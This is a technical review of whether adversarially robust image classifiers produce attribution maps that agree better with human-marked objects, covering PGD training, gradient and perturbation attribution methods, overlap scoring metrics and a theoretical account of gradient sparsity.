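# Do adversarially robust image classifiers produce attribution maps that better match the objects people mark?

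## Robust classifiers, attribution maps and the question of agreement with people

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Work on adversarial robustness began after researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer, and it led to training methods that make such changes harder to find. Researchers working separately on attribution try to show which pixels mattered to the answer, usually with a heatmap laid over the image. Around 2018, researchers noticed that heatmaps from classifiers trained for robustness looked less like static and more like the object in the picture than those from ordinary classifiers. They also seemed to highlight what a person would point to, such as the dog in a photograph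 of a dog.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated bound, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, give the formal version. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and write $f(x)_c$ for the score of class $c$. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if

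$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ should be small enough that the true label stays the same, so an altered picture of a dog still plainly shows a dog. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the network on a few more images.

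The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Ordinary training has only the outer minimisation.

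No formula gives the inner maximum, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point near the image and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each step computes how the loss would respond to a small change in every pixel value, moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls the result back inside the bound. After a fixed number of steps, the training procedure updates the weights on the altered image as it would on an ordinary training example. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a bound of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of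 clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. When they trained with a single large step instead, the network became robust only to that narrow kind of perturbation and had no resistance to PGD.

The formula above uses an l-infinity bound, which limits how much any single pixel value may change. An l2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For l2 training, the PGD step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, so values with a larger gradient change more. On a scale from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows every value in the image to change at the same time by up to about 1.6% of its range. An l2 budget of 3 sets no separate limit on each value. It is enough to turn three black pixels white, or to change every value in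 a 224 by 224 colour image by about 2/255.

RobustBench sets its budgets at 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for l-infinity on ImageNet, the large collection of photographs in a thousand classes that most research in this area uses. A typical l2 budget on ImageNet is 3. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) included it in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, for which they trained and released classifiers at nine l2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five l-infinity budgets up to 8/255. The table gives the clean accuracy they report for ResNet-50, a common architecture; the two middle columns follow from the definitions of the norms.

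| Training of the ResNet-50 | Largest change to one value (range 0 to 1) | Largest Euclidean length of the change | Clean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 75.80% |
| l2, budget 3 | 1 | 3 | 62.83% |
| l2, budget 5 | 1 | 5 | 56.13% |
| l-infinity, budget 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 63.86% |
| l-infinity, budget 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 54.53% |

An l2 bound has no fixed equivalent in l-infinity. The models trained at l2 of 3 and at l-infinity of 4/255 are within about a point of each other in accuracy on clean photographs, although the perturbations they learned to withstand differ in shape and size. A finding about attribution maps under one bound is therefore only suggestive about the other. Both models are also 12 or 13 points less accurate than the standard one, so comparing robust and standard maps means comparing classifiers of unequal accuracy, unless the test uses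 only images that both models classify correctly.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel or region a score meant to show how much it mattered to the classifier's output. The dozens of methods for producing these maps fall roughly into three families, based on the network's gradients, its internal activations, or its response to altered inputs.

The simplest gradient-based map is the input gradient, often called a saliency map. It is the derivative $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$ of the class score (or of the loss) with respect to each pixel value, often with the sign dropped, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. It measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which is not quite the same as importance. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), illustrates the difference with a one-input network that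 computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero even though the input raised the output to its maximum.

Integrated Gradients deals with such flat stretches by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

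The scores then add up exactly to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that if the signs are kept, this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the classifier, so SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoother model than the one under study. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits a pixel or region with the change in output when it joins a set of other features, averaged over all the orders in which the features could join. GradientSHAP estimates this credit from gradients taken at points between the image and baselines drawn at random from the data. KernelSHAP estimates it by masking parts of the input, so it belongs with the perturbation methods below.

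Activation-based methods build attribution maps from the output of a layer inside the network. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing roughly where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Class Activation Mapping (CAM) weights each grid by the strength of its connection to the class, adds the grids together, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. CAM requires a network that averages each grid and computes the final scores directly from those averages. GradCAM uses gradients to set the weights, so it does not have this requirement. For a ResNet-50 and a standard ImageNet image, the grid is only 7 by 7, so the result is a smooth blob rather than an outline.

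Perturbation-based methods change the input and observe the output. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average class score over the masks that left it visible. LIME divides the image into patches, switches patches on and off at random, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches were on; the coefficients are the attribution. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smooth mask of a given area that keeps the class score as high as possible. All three methods run the network many times per image, but only Extremal Perturbation needs the network's gradients, which it uses to find its mask.

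Different methods can give different maps for the same prediction without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between the two features when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives it all to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0), because only that feature differs from the baseline. They also cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A claim that robust models have better maps therefore depends on the attribution method used.

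### The first observation

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They set out mainly to show that robustness reduces ordinary accuracy, then examined its possible benefits. They trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a reduced ImageNet whose classes they had merged into broad animal groups such as dog, bird and insect. For these datasets, the l-infinity budgets were 0.3, 4/255 and 0.005, and the l2 budgets were 1.5, 0.314 and 1, respectively. The l-infinity training on the reduced ImageNet was mild, since 0.005 is about 1.3/255, a third of the budget that has since become usual. On CIFAR-10, robust training at 4/255 raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.08% to 57.79% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.20% to 86.54%.

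For each model, Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as a picture. They applied no smoothing, and for the colour images they only cut off extreme values and rescaled the rest. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while they wrote that the robust models' gradients "align well with perceptually relevant features", such as edges. They reasoned that people do not react to tiny pixel changes either, so a classifier trained to ignore them should end up closer to human vision. They also allowed the attack to make far larger changes than in training (an l2 length of 40 on the reduced ImageNet, against 1). The altered images for robust models began to resemble another class, while those for standard models still looked like noisy versions of the original.

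All of this evidence came from looking at pictures. Nobody marked the objects in the test images or computed a score. The appendix adds gradients for ten randomly chosen samples from each dataset, which guards against cherry-picking but doesn't measure how well the gradients match the objects. Tsipras and colleagues themselves called the experiments "only exploratory", and they claimed less than later readers have sometimes inferred. In a photograph of a dog in front of a fence, a gradient that traces every edge would look far cleaner than static without favouring the dog.

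The cleanness of an attribution map is easy to measure without involving people. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured how concentrated the input gradient is with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total. A map can have a high index even if those few pixels are in the wrong place. With l-infinity adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255, which is very large), the index rose from 0.49 to 0.68. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 0.51 to 0.53 with a budget of 1/255. The smaller gain on ImageNette could come from the different dataset, the smaller budget or both, but it suggests that adversarial training on photographs does not automatically produce concentrated gradients.

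### What can stand for the object a person points to

Measuring whether attribution maps agree with people requires a record of what people consider relevant. The most common record, and the one that takes the least work, is the bounding box, an upright rectangle that an annotator draws around the object. ImageNet supplies boxes for many of its images. A box fits a round object fairly well, but a box around a heron or a bicycle contains mostly background. A segmentation mask follows the object's outline and so leaves out the background, but it takes much more work to draw. Both record only where the object is, not which parts make it recognizable, so a zebra's hooves count as much as its stripes.

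In click studies, people mark the places in an image that they think most help to recognise the object, and the marks of many people are combined into a heatmap. Gaze, recorded with an eye tracker, shows where people look while they carry out a task. They don't have to judge relevance consciously, but they also look at faces, text and bright spots that have nothing to do with the class. In rating studies, people judge the attribution map itself instead of marking the image. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, asked 65 participants about maps from differently trained models, including whether they found them sufficient and trustworthy. Ratings can reflect qualities that no overlap score captures, but people may also rate a map highly because it looks attractive.

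### Plausibility and faithfulness

All of these records test plausibility, which is how well an attribution map agrees with what people consider relevant. Faithfulness is how well the map agrees with what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly against a box around the boat. A map that highlighted the boat would score well but misrepresent how the classifier made its decision.

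An attribution map can show a recognizable object while reflecting little of what the classifier learned. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, looked much the same as before. The objects visible in them therefore came largely from the image and the network's architecture. Nielsen and colleagues also warn against judging explanations by eye, and add that there is no ground-truth explanation to check them against. Boxes and click maps provide ground truth about an object's position or human judgement, but they are only a proxy for what the classifier uses.

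Adversarial training changes the classifier and may also change how well the attribution map shows what the classifier relies on. Agreement with people could therefore rise for two reasons. A standard model might already rely on the dog in a photo but have a gradient too noisy to show it, and adversarial training could remove the noise without changing how much the model uses the dog. Adversarial training could also shift the model's reliance from the grass to the dog. An overlap score cannot distinguish these cases. Doing so requires altering the image, for instance by replacing the background, and measuring how accuracy changes.

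Two questions remain, and they need different evidence. The first is whether the attribution maps of robust models agree better with what people mark, and if so, by how much, for which methods and under which norm. The second is whether robust models use the object more than standard models do.

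## How overlap with an annotated object is scored

Researchers score overlap in several ways, all of which compare an attribution map with an annotated region, usually a bounding box. The methods differ in how much of the map they use, and this difference can reverse a comparison between two models. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without the formula, the threshold and the score that an uninformative map would get.

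### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

An attribution map gives every pixel $i$ a score $s_i$, whereas a box only divides the pixels into inside and outside. To compare the two, researchers usually pick a threshold $\tau$ and keep the pixels that reach it, $A = \{i : s_i \geq \tau\}$. Write $B$ for the pixels of the annotated region and $|A|$ for the number of pixels in $A$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}.$$

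Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie in the box, and recall is the share of the box that the map selects. A map can reach perfect precision by selecting one pixel on the dog's nose, and perfect recall by selecting the whole photograph. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

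The right-hand form also goes by the name of the Dice coefficient. Intersection over union (IoU) instead divides the shared pixels by all the pixels that belong to either region:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}.$$

The second equality holds because $|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|$. On a single image, F1 and IoU always rank maps in the same order, and an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 2/3. Their averages over many images can rank models differently. If one model has an F1 of 0.5 on each of two images and another has 0.1 and 0.9, the mean F1 is 0.5 for both, but the mean IoU is 0.33 for the first and 0.44 for the second.

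### A worked example

Take a photograph in which the box covers 40% of the pixels, and compare five selections.

| Pixels selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the image, all inside the box | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5% of the image, at random | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 40% of the image, 70% of them inside | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 40% of the image, at random | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
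| The whole image | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The map in the first row selects only pixels inside the box, but its F1 is just 0.22 because it leaves out seven eighths of the box. No other map that selects 5% of the image could score higher. Selecting a random 15% of the pixels would also score 0.22, and selecting the whole image, which requires no information, scores 0.57.

In general, if a map selects a fraction $a$ of the image at random and the box covers a fraction $b$, its precision is about $b$ and its recall about $a$, so

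$$F_1^{\text{random}} \approx \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This chance level rises with the selected area and with the size of the box. Selecting the whole image gives an F1 of 0.18 when the box covers 10% of the image and 0.75 when it covers 60%. The 5% map's F1 is 2.5 times the chance level for a random selection of the same size, while the 40% map's is only 1.75 times. So which of two models scores higher can depend on how many pixels their maps select and how big the boxes are, even if one of them places its highest attribution scores more accurately.

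### Localisation accuracy at an IoU of 0.5

Weakly supervised object localisation is the task of finding an object with a model that has learned only from image labels, and it has a score of its own. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, set out the procedure. It rescales each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest 1, applies the threshold, keeps the largest connected group of selected pixels and draws the tightest box around that group. An image counts as a hit if this box overlaps the annotated one with an IoU of at least $\delta$, normally 0.5:

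$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),\,B^{(n)}\big) \geq \delta\Big].$$

Drawing a box around the selected pixels fills in the gaps between them. A gradient that traces only the outline of a bird can therefore produce a box around the whole bird, although its pixel recall is low. But if the high-scoring pixels form specks that don't touch, the box surrounds only the largest speck and is tiny, even when nearly all the specks are on the bird. A less noisy map may therefore score much higher on this measure without highlighting a different part of the picture.

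Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map that ignores the image can still score well. Choe and colleagues tested one such map, a round Gaussian blob at the centre, and it localised the object in 52.5% of ImageNet images. CAM averaged 63.5% over three architectures, only 11 points more. The best of the five later localisation methods they tested added 0.3 points to CAM's average. A network they trained directly on ten annotated images per class reached 66.3%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore not far above the score from using the same centred box for every image.

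The cutoff also discards most of the information in the overlap. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that an IoU of 1% and one of 49.9% both count as zero. On a standard collection of bird photographs, one method reached a box accuracy of 98.45% while its average IoU was 73.12%. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), a longer follow-up by Choe and colleagues, averages the accuracy at IoU cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also takes the best match among the boxes around all the groups of pixels, instead of using only the largest group. On this revised measure, the centred blob scored 48.9% and CAM scored 62.4%.

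An older variant of the score counts a hit only if the model also classifies the image correctly. Choe and colleagues advise against it because it mixes classification with localization, and they always use the map for the correct class. Mixing the two would especially distort results for robust models, which are less accurate on clean images. They could locate the object more often and still score lower.

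### Scores that use no threshold

The pointing game looks only at the pixel with the highest attribution and asks whether it lies in the box:

$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_i s_i^{(n)} \in B^{(n)}\Big].$$

In the pointing game, a random peak hits the box with a probability equal to the share of the image that the box covers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight ordinary classifiers, using 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with segmentation masks. The boxes, drawn tightly around each mask, covered 59% of the image on average, and random peaks hit them 61% of the time. On a ResNet-50, the plain input gradient scored 82%, and eight of the eleven methods that apply to that network scored at least 92%. An improvement from adversarial training would therefore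 be hard to detect with the pointing game, at least for those eight methods.

The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. It adds up the attribution inside the region and divides by the total:

$$\text{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad s_i \geq 0.$$

For a uniform or random map, this score equals the region's share of the image. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity, called relevance mass accuracy, with only positive attribution in the numerator. The formula has no threshold, but the score depends on the attribution values as well as their order. If a map has 70% of its total inside a box that covers 40% of the image, adding a constant to every pixel so that the total doubles keeps the pixels in the same order but lowers the score to 0.55. Squaring the values also preserves their order and usually changes the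 score. Studies that take absolute values may also report different numbers for the same gradient than studies that drop negative values.

Relevance rank accuracy depends on the order alone. It selects the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, where $k$ is the number of pixels in the annotated region, and reports the share that fall inside:

$$\text{RRA} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(s) \cap B|}{k}, \qquad k = |B|.$$

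Precision, recall and F1 all equal rank accuracy here because the selection and the region are the same size. In the worked example, the map that selects 40% of the image has a rank accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.40 expected by chance.

Karimzadeh and colleagues used both scores to compare Integrated Gradients with their own method, which encloses the evidence in one smooth contour. On 100 ImageNet images and a standard ResNet-50, the contour method scored much higher by mass (0.779 against 0.632) but slightly lower by rank (0.596 against 0.614). This is probably because, when the contour is smaller than the annotated region, pixels with scores close to zero fill the rest of the top $k$, and their order means little. Integrated Gradients had a much lower rank accuracy, 0.432, on COCO, which has busier scenes. The chance level depends on the annotated area, so without knowing that area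 one cannot tell how much of the drop reflects worse maps.

### Choosing the threshold

F1, IoU and localisation accuracy all need a threshold, and researchers have set it in different ways. The follow-up by Choe and colleagues lists the rules used in earlier localisation papers. The original CAM work kept pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, a later method used 15%, another used a grid search, and one group chose a value after looking at a few example pictures.

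Comparing methods at one fixed threshold can make newer methods look better when they are not. Choe and colleagues show a photograph of a duck for which CAM gives high scores only to the face, while two later methods spread high scores over the body. At a given threshold, the later maps select more of the duck and so yield a larger box. When each method uses its own best threshold, all three boxes overlap the annotated box by about the same amount.

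The comparison between robust and standard models has the same weakness, because adversarial training can concentrate attribution on fewer pixels, as Bhusal and colleagues showed with Gini indices. A threshold at 20% of the maximum will then generally select a different number of pixels from each model's map, so the robust model's F1 may be higher or lower even if the same pixels rank highest in both maps.

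One remedy is to tune the threshold separately for each model on held-out images and then freeze it. Choe and colleagues' score instead uses the threshold that works best on the test images, which treats all methods alike but relies on the test annotations to choose the threshold. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that this breaks the rules of a task in which models are supposed to learn without boxes, and evaluates on a separate set of bird photographs. For ImageNet, the threshold can be tuned on 10,000 newer images, ten per class, that Choe and colleagues annotated with boxes.

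When boxes are large, a map of pure noise gets its best F1 from a threshold that selects the whole image. In the worked example, tuning the threshold for F1 raises the noise map's score from 0.40 to 0.57, so a model with informative maps appears to have a smaller lead over noise than it does when both maps select 40% of the image.

The other remedy is to select the same number of pixels from every model's map, either a fixed share of the image or, as in relevance rank accuracy, as many as the annotated region contains. Both models then have the same chance level, and F1 can differ only because of which pixels rank highest. This makes it a cleaner test of whether robust maps fall on the object more than standard maps do. A fixed share suits some objects better than others, but reporting results at several shares deals with much of this problem. Matching the annotated area uses information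 that no one would have for a new image.

A third approach summarises all thresholds in one score. For images with masks, Choe and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve. On photographs from OpenImages, another annotated collection, their centred-blob baseline scored 45.8% and CAM scored 59.1%, so the baseline is high here too.

A simpler method is to average F1 over a list of thresholds, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) do in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, select the pixels above each of 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and compare each selection with the ImageNet-S mask. On a standard ResNet101, Integrated Gradients scored 0.120, SmoothGrad 0.182 and their own method 0.242. These scores look low partly because few pixels pass the higher thresholds, which brings recall close to zero. For an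 object that covers 18% of the image, selecting every pixel would score 0.31, higher than all three methods.

The average also depends heavily on how steeply the scores fall away from the peak. IDGI, another method in Myana and colleagues' comparison, had an F1 of only 0.035. But it scored 0.492, against 0.489 for their method, on a test that reveals pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest and records how the classifier's confidence recovers. That test uses only the order of the pixels. At each step of the calculation, both methods rank pixels by the squared gradient but convert it into weights differently. Much of the sevenfold gap in F1 may therefore come from the spread of the scores, and less from where the highest ones lie. Myana and colleagues attribute their larger gains in localisation to properties that a ranking cannot capture.

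They also report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which the selection and the mask agree. It barely differs between methods, with values between 63% and 66% on the ResNet101. Background pixels outnumber object pixels, so even an almost empty selection agrees with the mask on most pixels.

### What boxes get wrong, and what masks correct

Scoring against a box instead of a mask can rank a useless map above an exact one. In the images of Nishankar and colleagues, the masks cover 18% of the picture on average and the boxes around them 59%, so objects fill less than a third of the total box area. For an image with these average proportions, a map that traced the object perfectly would have an F1 of only 0.47 against the box, while a map that selected the entire image would score 0.74. Against the mask, the perfect map would score 1 and the whole-image map 0.31.

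Scoring is also harder when a picture contains several objects, because ImageNet may give each its own box and researchers handle these boxes differently. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, counts the union of the boxes as foreground. Choe and colleagues record a hit if the predicted box matches any one of them, and Karimzadeh and colleagues merge multiple annotations into a single mask or box. If a photograph shows two dogs at opposite ends of a sofa and the map covers only one, Choe and colleagues' rule can give a full score, while recall under Karjauv's rule is about half. A single box around both dogs would also count the sofa between them as part of the object.

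Scores against masks are lower than scores against boxes, as one would expect. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the pointing game with boxes on three of the eight classifiers that Nishankar and colleagues tested, and between 0.51 and 0.60 in the energy-based version with masks. They conclude that using boxes badly overstates how well the maps localise. But the comparison replaces the single highest pixel with the whole map as well as the box with a mask, so the drop does not measure the effect of the box alone. The order of the methods also changed. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight classifiers. The chance level with masks is 0.18, which also leaves far more room for a difference to show than with boxes.

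Even against a perfect mask, a model that recognises ducks by their heads will have low recall. Choe and colleagues give a more awkward case, in which the background is better evidence for the class than part of the object is. Suppose a map scores each patch of an image by the true probability of the class given that patch. They prove that a single threshold can separate object from background only if

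$$\frac{p(\text{class} \mid \text{object patch})}{p(\text{class} \mid \text{background patch})} \geq 1$$

for essentially every such pair of patches. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and few visible feet, so a patch of water may point to "duck" more strongly than a patch showing a foot. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then includes the water as well. More photographs of water without ducks would lower the water's score, but that would change the data from which the classifier learns.

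## What theory predicts about robust models' attribution maps

A theory of robust models' attribution maps has to specify whether adversarial training leaves attribution on the object's pixels or on the pixels that carry information about the label. These can differ, because the background can be better evidence for a class than part of the object is. Some accounts predict only a cleaner map, with less pixel noise, in which a person can make out the picture. Others predict a sparser map, with most of the attribution on few pixels. Neither property guarantees that the attribution falls on the object, and only a prediction that it does would bear directly on whether robust maps match what people mark.

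### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

The adversarial training objective contains no term for the gradient, but with a small budget it behaves as if it did. Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Under an l-infinity bound, every $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The sum is largest when each pixel value moves the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$, and so

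$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = L(x) + \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

Under an l2 bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ to $\|\delta\|_2\|g\|_2$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient reaches this limit and adds $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ to the loss. In general, bounding the perturbation in one norm penalizes the gradient in the dual norm, $\|g\|_\star = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. The dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual.

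The l1 penalty favours sparse gradients, but the l2 penalty does not. A gradient over 10,000 pixels has a Euclidean length of 1 whether it has a single non-zero entry of 1 or 0.01 everywhere. The l2 penalty is the same in both cases, but the l1 norm is 1 for the concentrated gradient and 100 for the spread-out one. The l1 penalty also pulls every non-zero entry towards zero with equal force, while the pull of the l2 penalty is proportional to $g_i/\|g\|_2$ and so hardly affects small entries. Training under an l-infinity bound should therefore remove weak entries, while l2 training should shrink the gradient without making it sparse.

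This argument is first-order, so it becomes less accurate as the budget grows. When Mądry and colleagues used the single large step $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$ as a training attack, it failed. A network can thus do well against the linear approximation while its true loss rises steeply elsewhere within the bound. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking all the entries of $g$ in proportion, which doesn't change how the map looks after it is rescaled for display.

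The penalty also applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas many attribution maps use the gradient of one class score. With two classes and a single score, the two gradients are proportional. With many classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is a mixture,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\,\nabla_x f_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. A sparse mixture does not guarantee that each class score has a sparse gradient.

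### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has to separate ducks ($y=+1$) from other birds ($y=-1$) with the score $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. Shift the pixel values so that pixel $i$ averages $a_i$ in photographs of ducks and $-a_i$ in the others, and call $a_i$ its mean signal. The margin $y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is correct, then averages $\sum_i w_i a_i$. An l-infinity attack moves every pixel against its weight and takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ off the margin. With positive weights, the average margin under attack is

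$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - \varepsilon).$$

With a budget of 8/255, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.031. The table gives the contribution of three groups of pixels when every weight is 1.

| Pixels | Number | Mean signal | Contribution on clean images | Contribution under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pixels, anywhere in the picture | 2,500 | 0.02 | 50.0 | −28.4 |
| Strong pixels on the bird | 100 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
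| Strong pixels in the water | 100 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 26.9 |

Ordinary training gives weight to the weak pixels because together they contribute as much as the bird. But the attack can shift each weak pixel by more than its signal, so under attack these pixels count towards the wrong answer, and the best weight for them is zero. The strong pixels on the bird lose only 6% of their contribution and the water pixels about 10%, so both groups keep their weights. Adversarial training therefore filters pixels by the strength of their signal. The formula does not depend on whether a pixel belongs to the bird, so a weak pixel on the bird's wing gets zero weight, just like the weak pixels in the sky.

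The effect of adversarial training on overlap with the annotation depends on the data. If the bird covers 40% of the picture and the weak pixels are scattered evenly, adversarial training raises the bird's share of the total weight from 41% to 50%. With 300 strong water pixels instead of 100, it lowers the bird's share from 38% to 25%, and the map becomes much sparser but agrees less well with the annotation.

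The budget is the cutoff. With a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, the pixels with a signal of 0.02 would still contribute under attack and keep some weight. An l2 attack has no such cutoff. Its shrinking effect on a weight falls to zero as the weight approaches zero, so even a very weak pixel keeps a small weight.

In photographs, a duck can appear anywhere in the frame, so hardly any fixed pixel has a strong mean signal. Deep networks respond to patterns wherever they occur. The example applies to them only loosely, in that adversarial training should discard patterns that a small perturbation can erase or reverse.

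### Sparser maps in networks with one or two layers

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) made this linear argument rigorous in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They considered one-layer networks whose loss is a convex, non-decreasing function $h$ of the negative margin, a class that includes logistic regression. For these networks, the loss under the worst l-infinity attack is exactly $h(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$.

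Finding the weights at the end of training proved too hard, so they calculated the average change in a weight during one training step on a random attacked example. Take a pixel that is independent of all the others once the label is known, and suppose its weight is positive. The average change satisfies

$$\Delta_i \le c\,(a_i - \varepsilon),$$

where $c \geq 0$ is the average slope of the loss. If the signal is below $\varepsilon$, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster the further the signal falls short. From a weight of exactly zero, the average step is $c\,a_i$, which moves the weight slightly outwards again. The weight of a weak pixel should therefore hover around zero.

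Independence is a strong assumption for photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The theorem allows for groups of dependent pixels, but it then applies only to a weighted average over the group, so a weak pixel in a strong group may keep its weight. If a pixel's weight does shrink to zero, so does its Integrated Gradients score, because in a one-layer network that score is proportional to $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

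Chalasani and colleagues then tested whether deeper networks behave the same way. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated Integrated Gradients maps were, and compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus an l1 penalty on the weights. The table gives the increase in the index over ordinary training without the penalty. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, while Mushroom and Spambase are tables of features of mushrooms and e-mails.

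| Data and model | l-infinity budget | Gini increase, adversarial training | Gini increase, l1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom, logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase, logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

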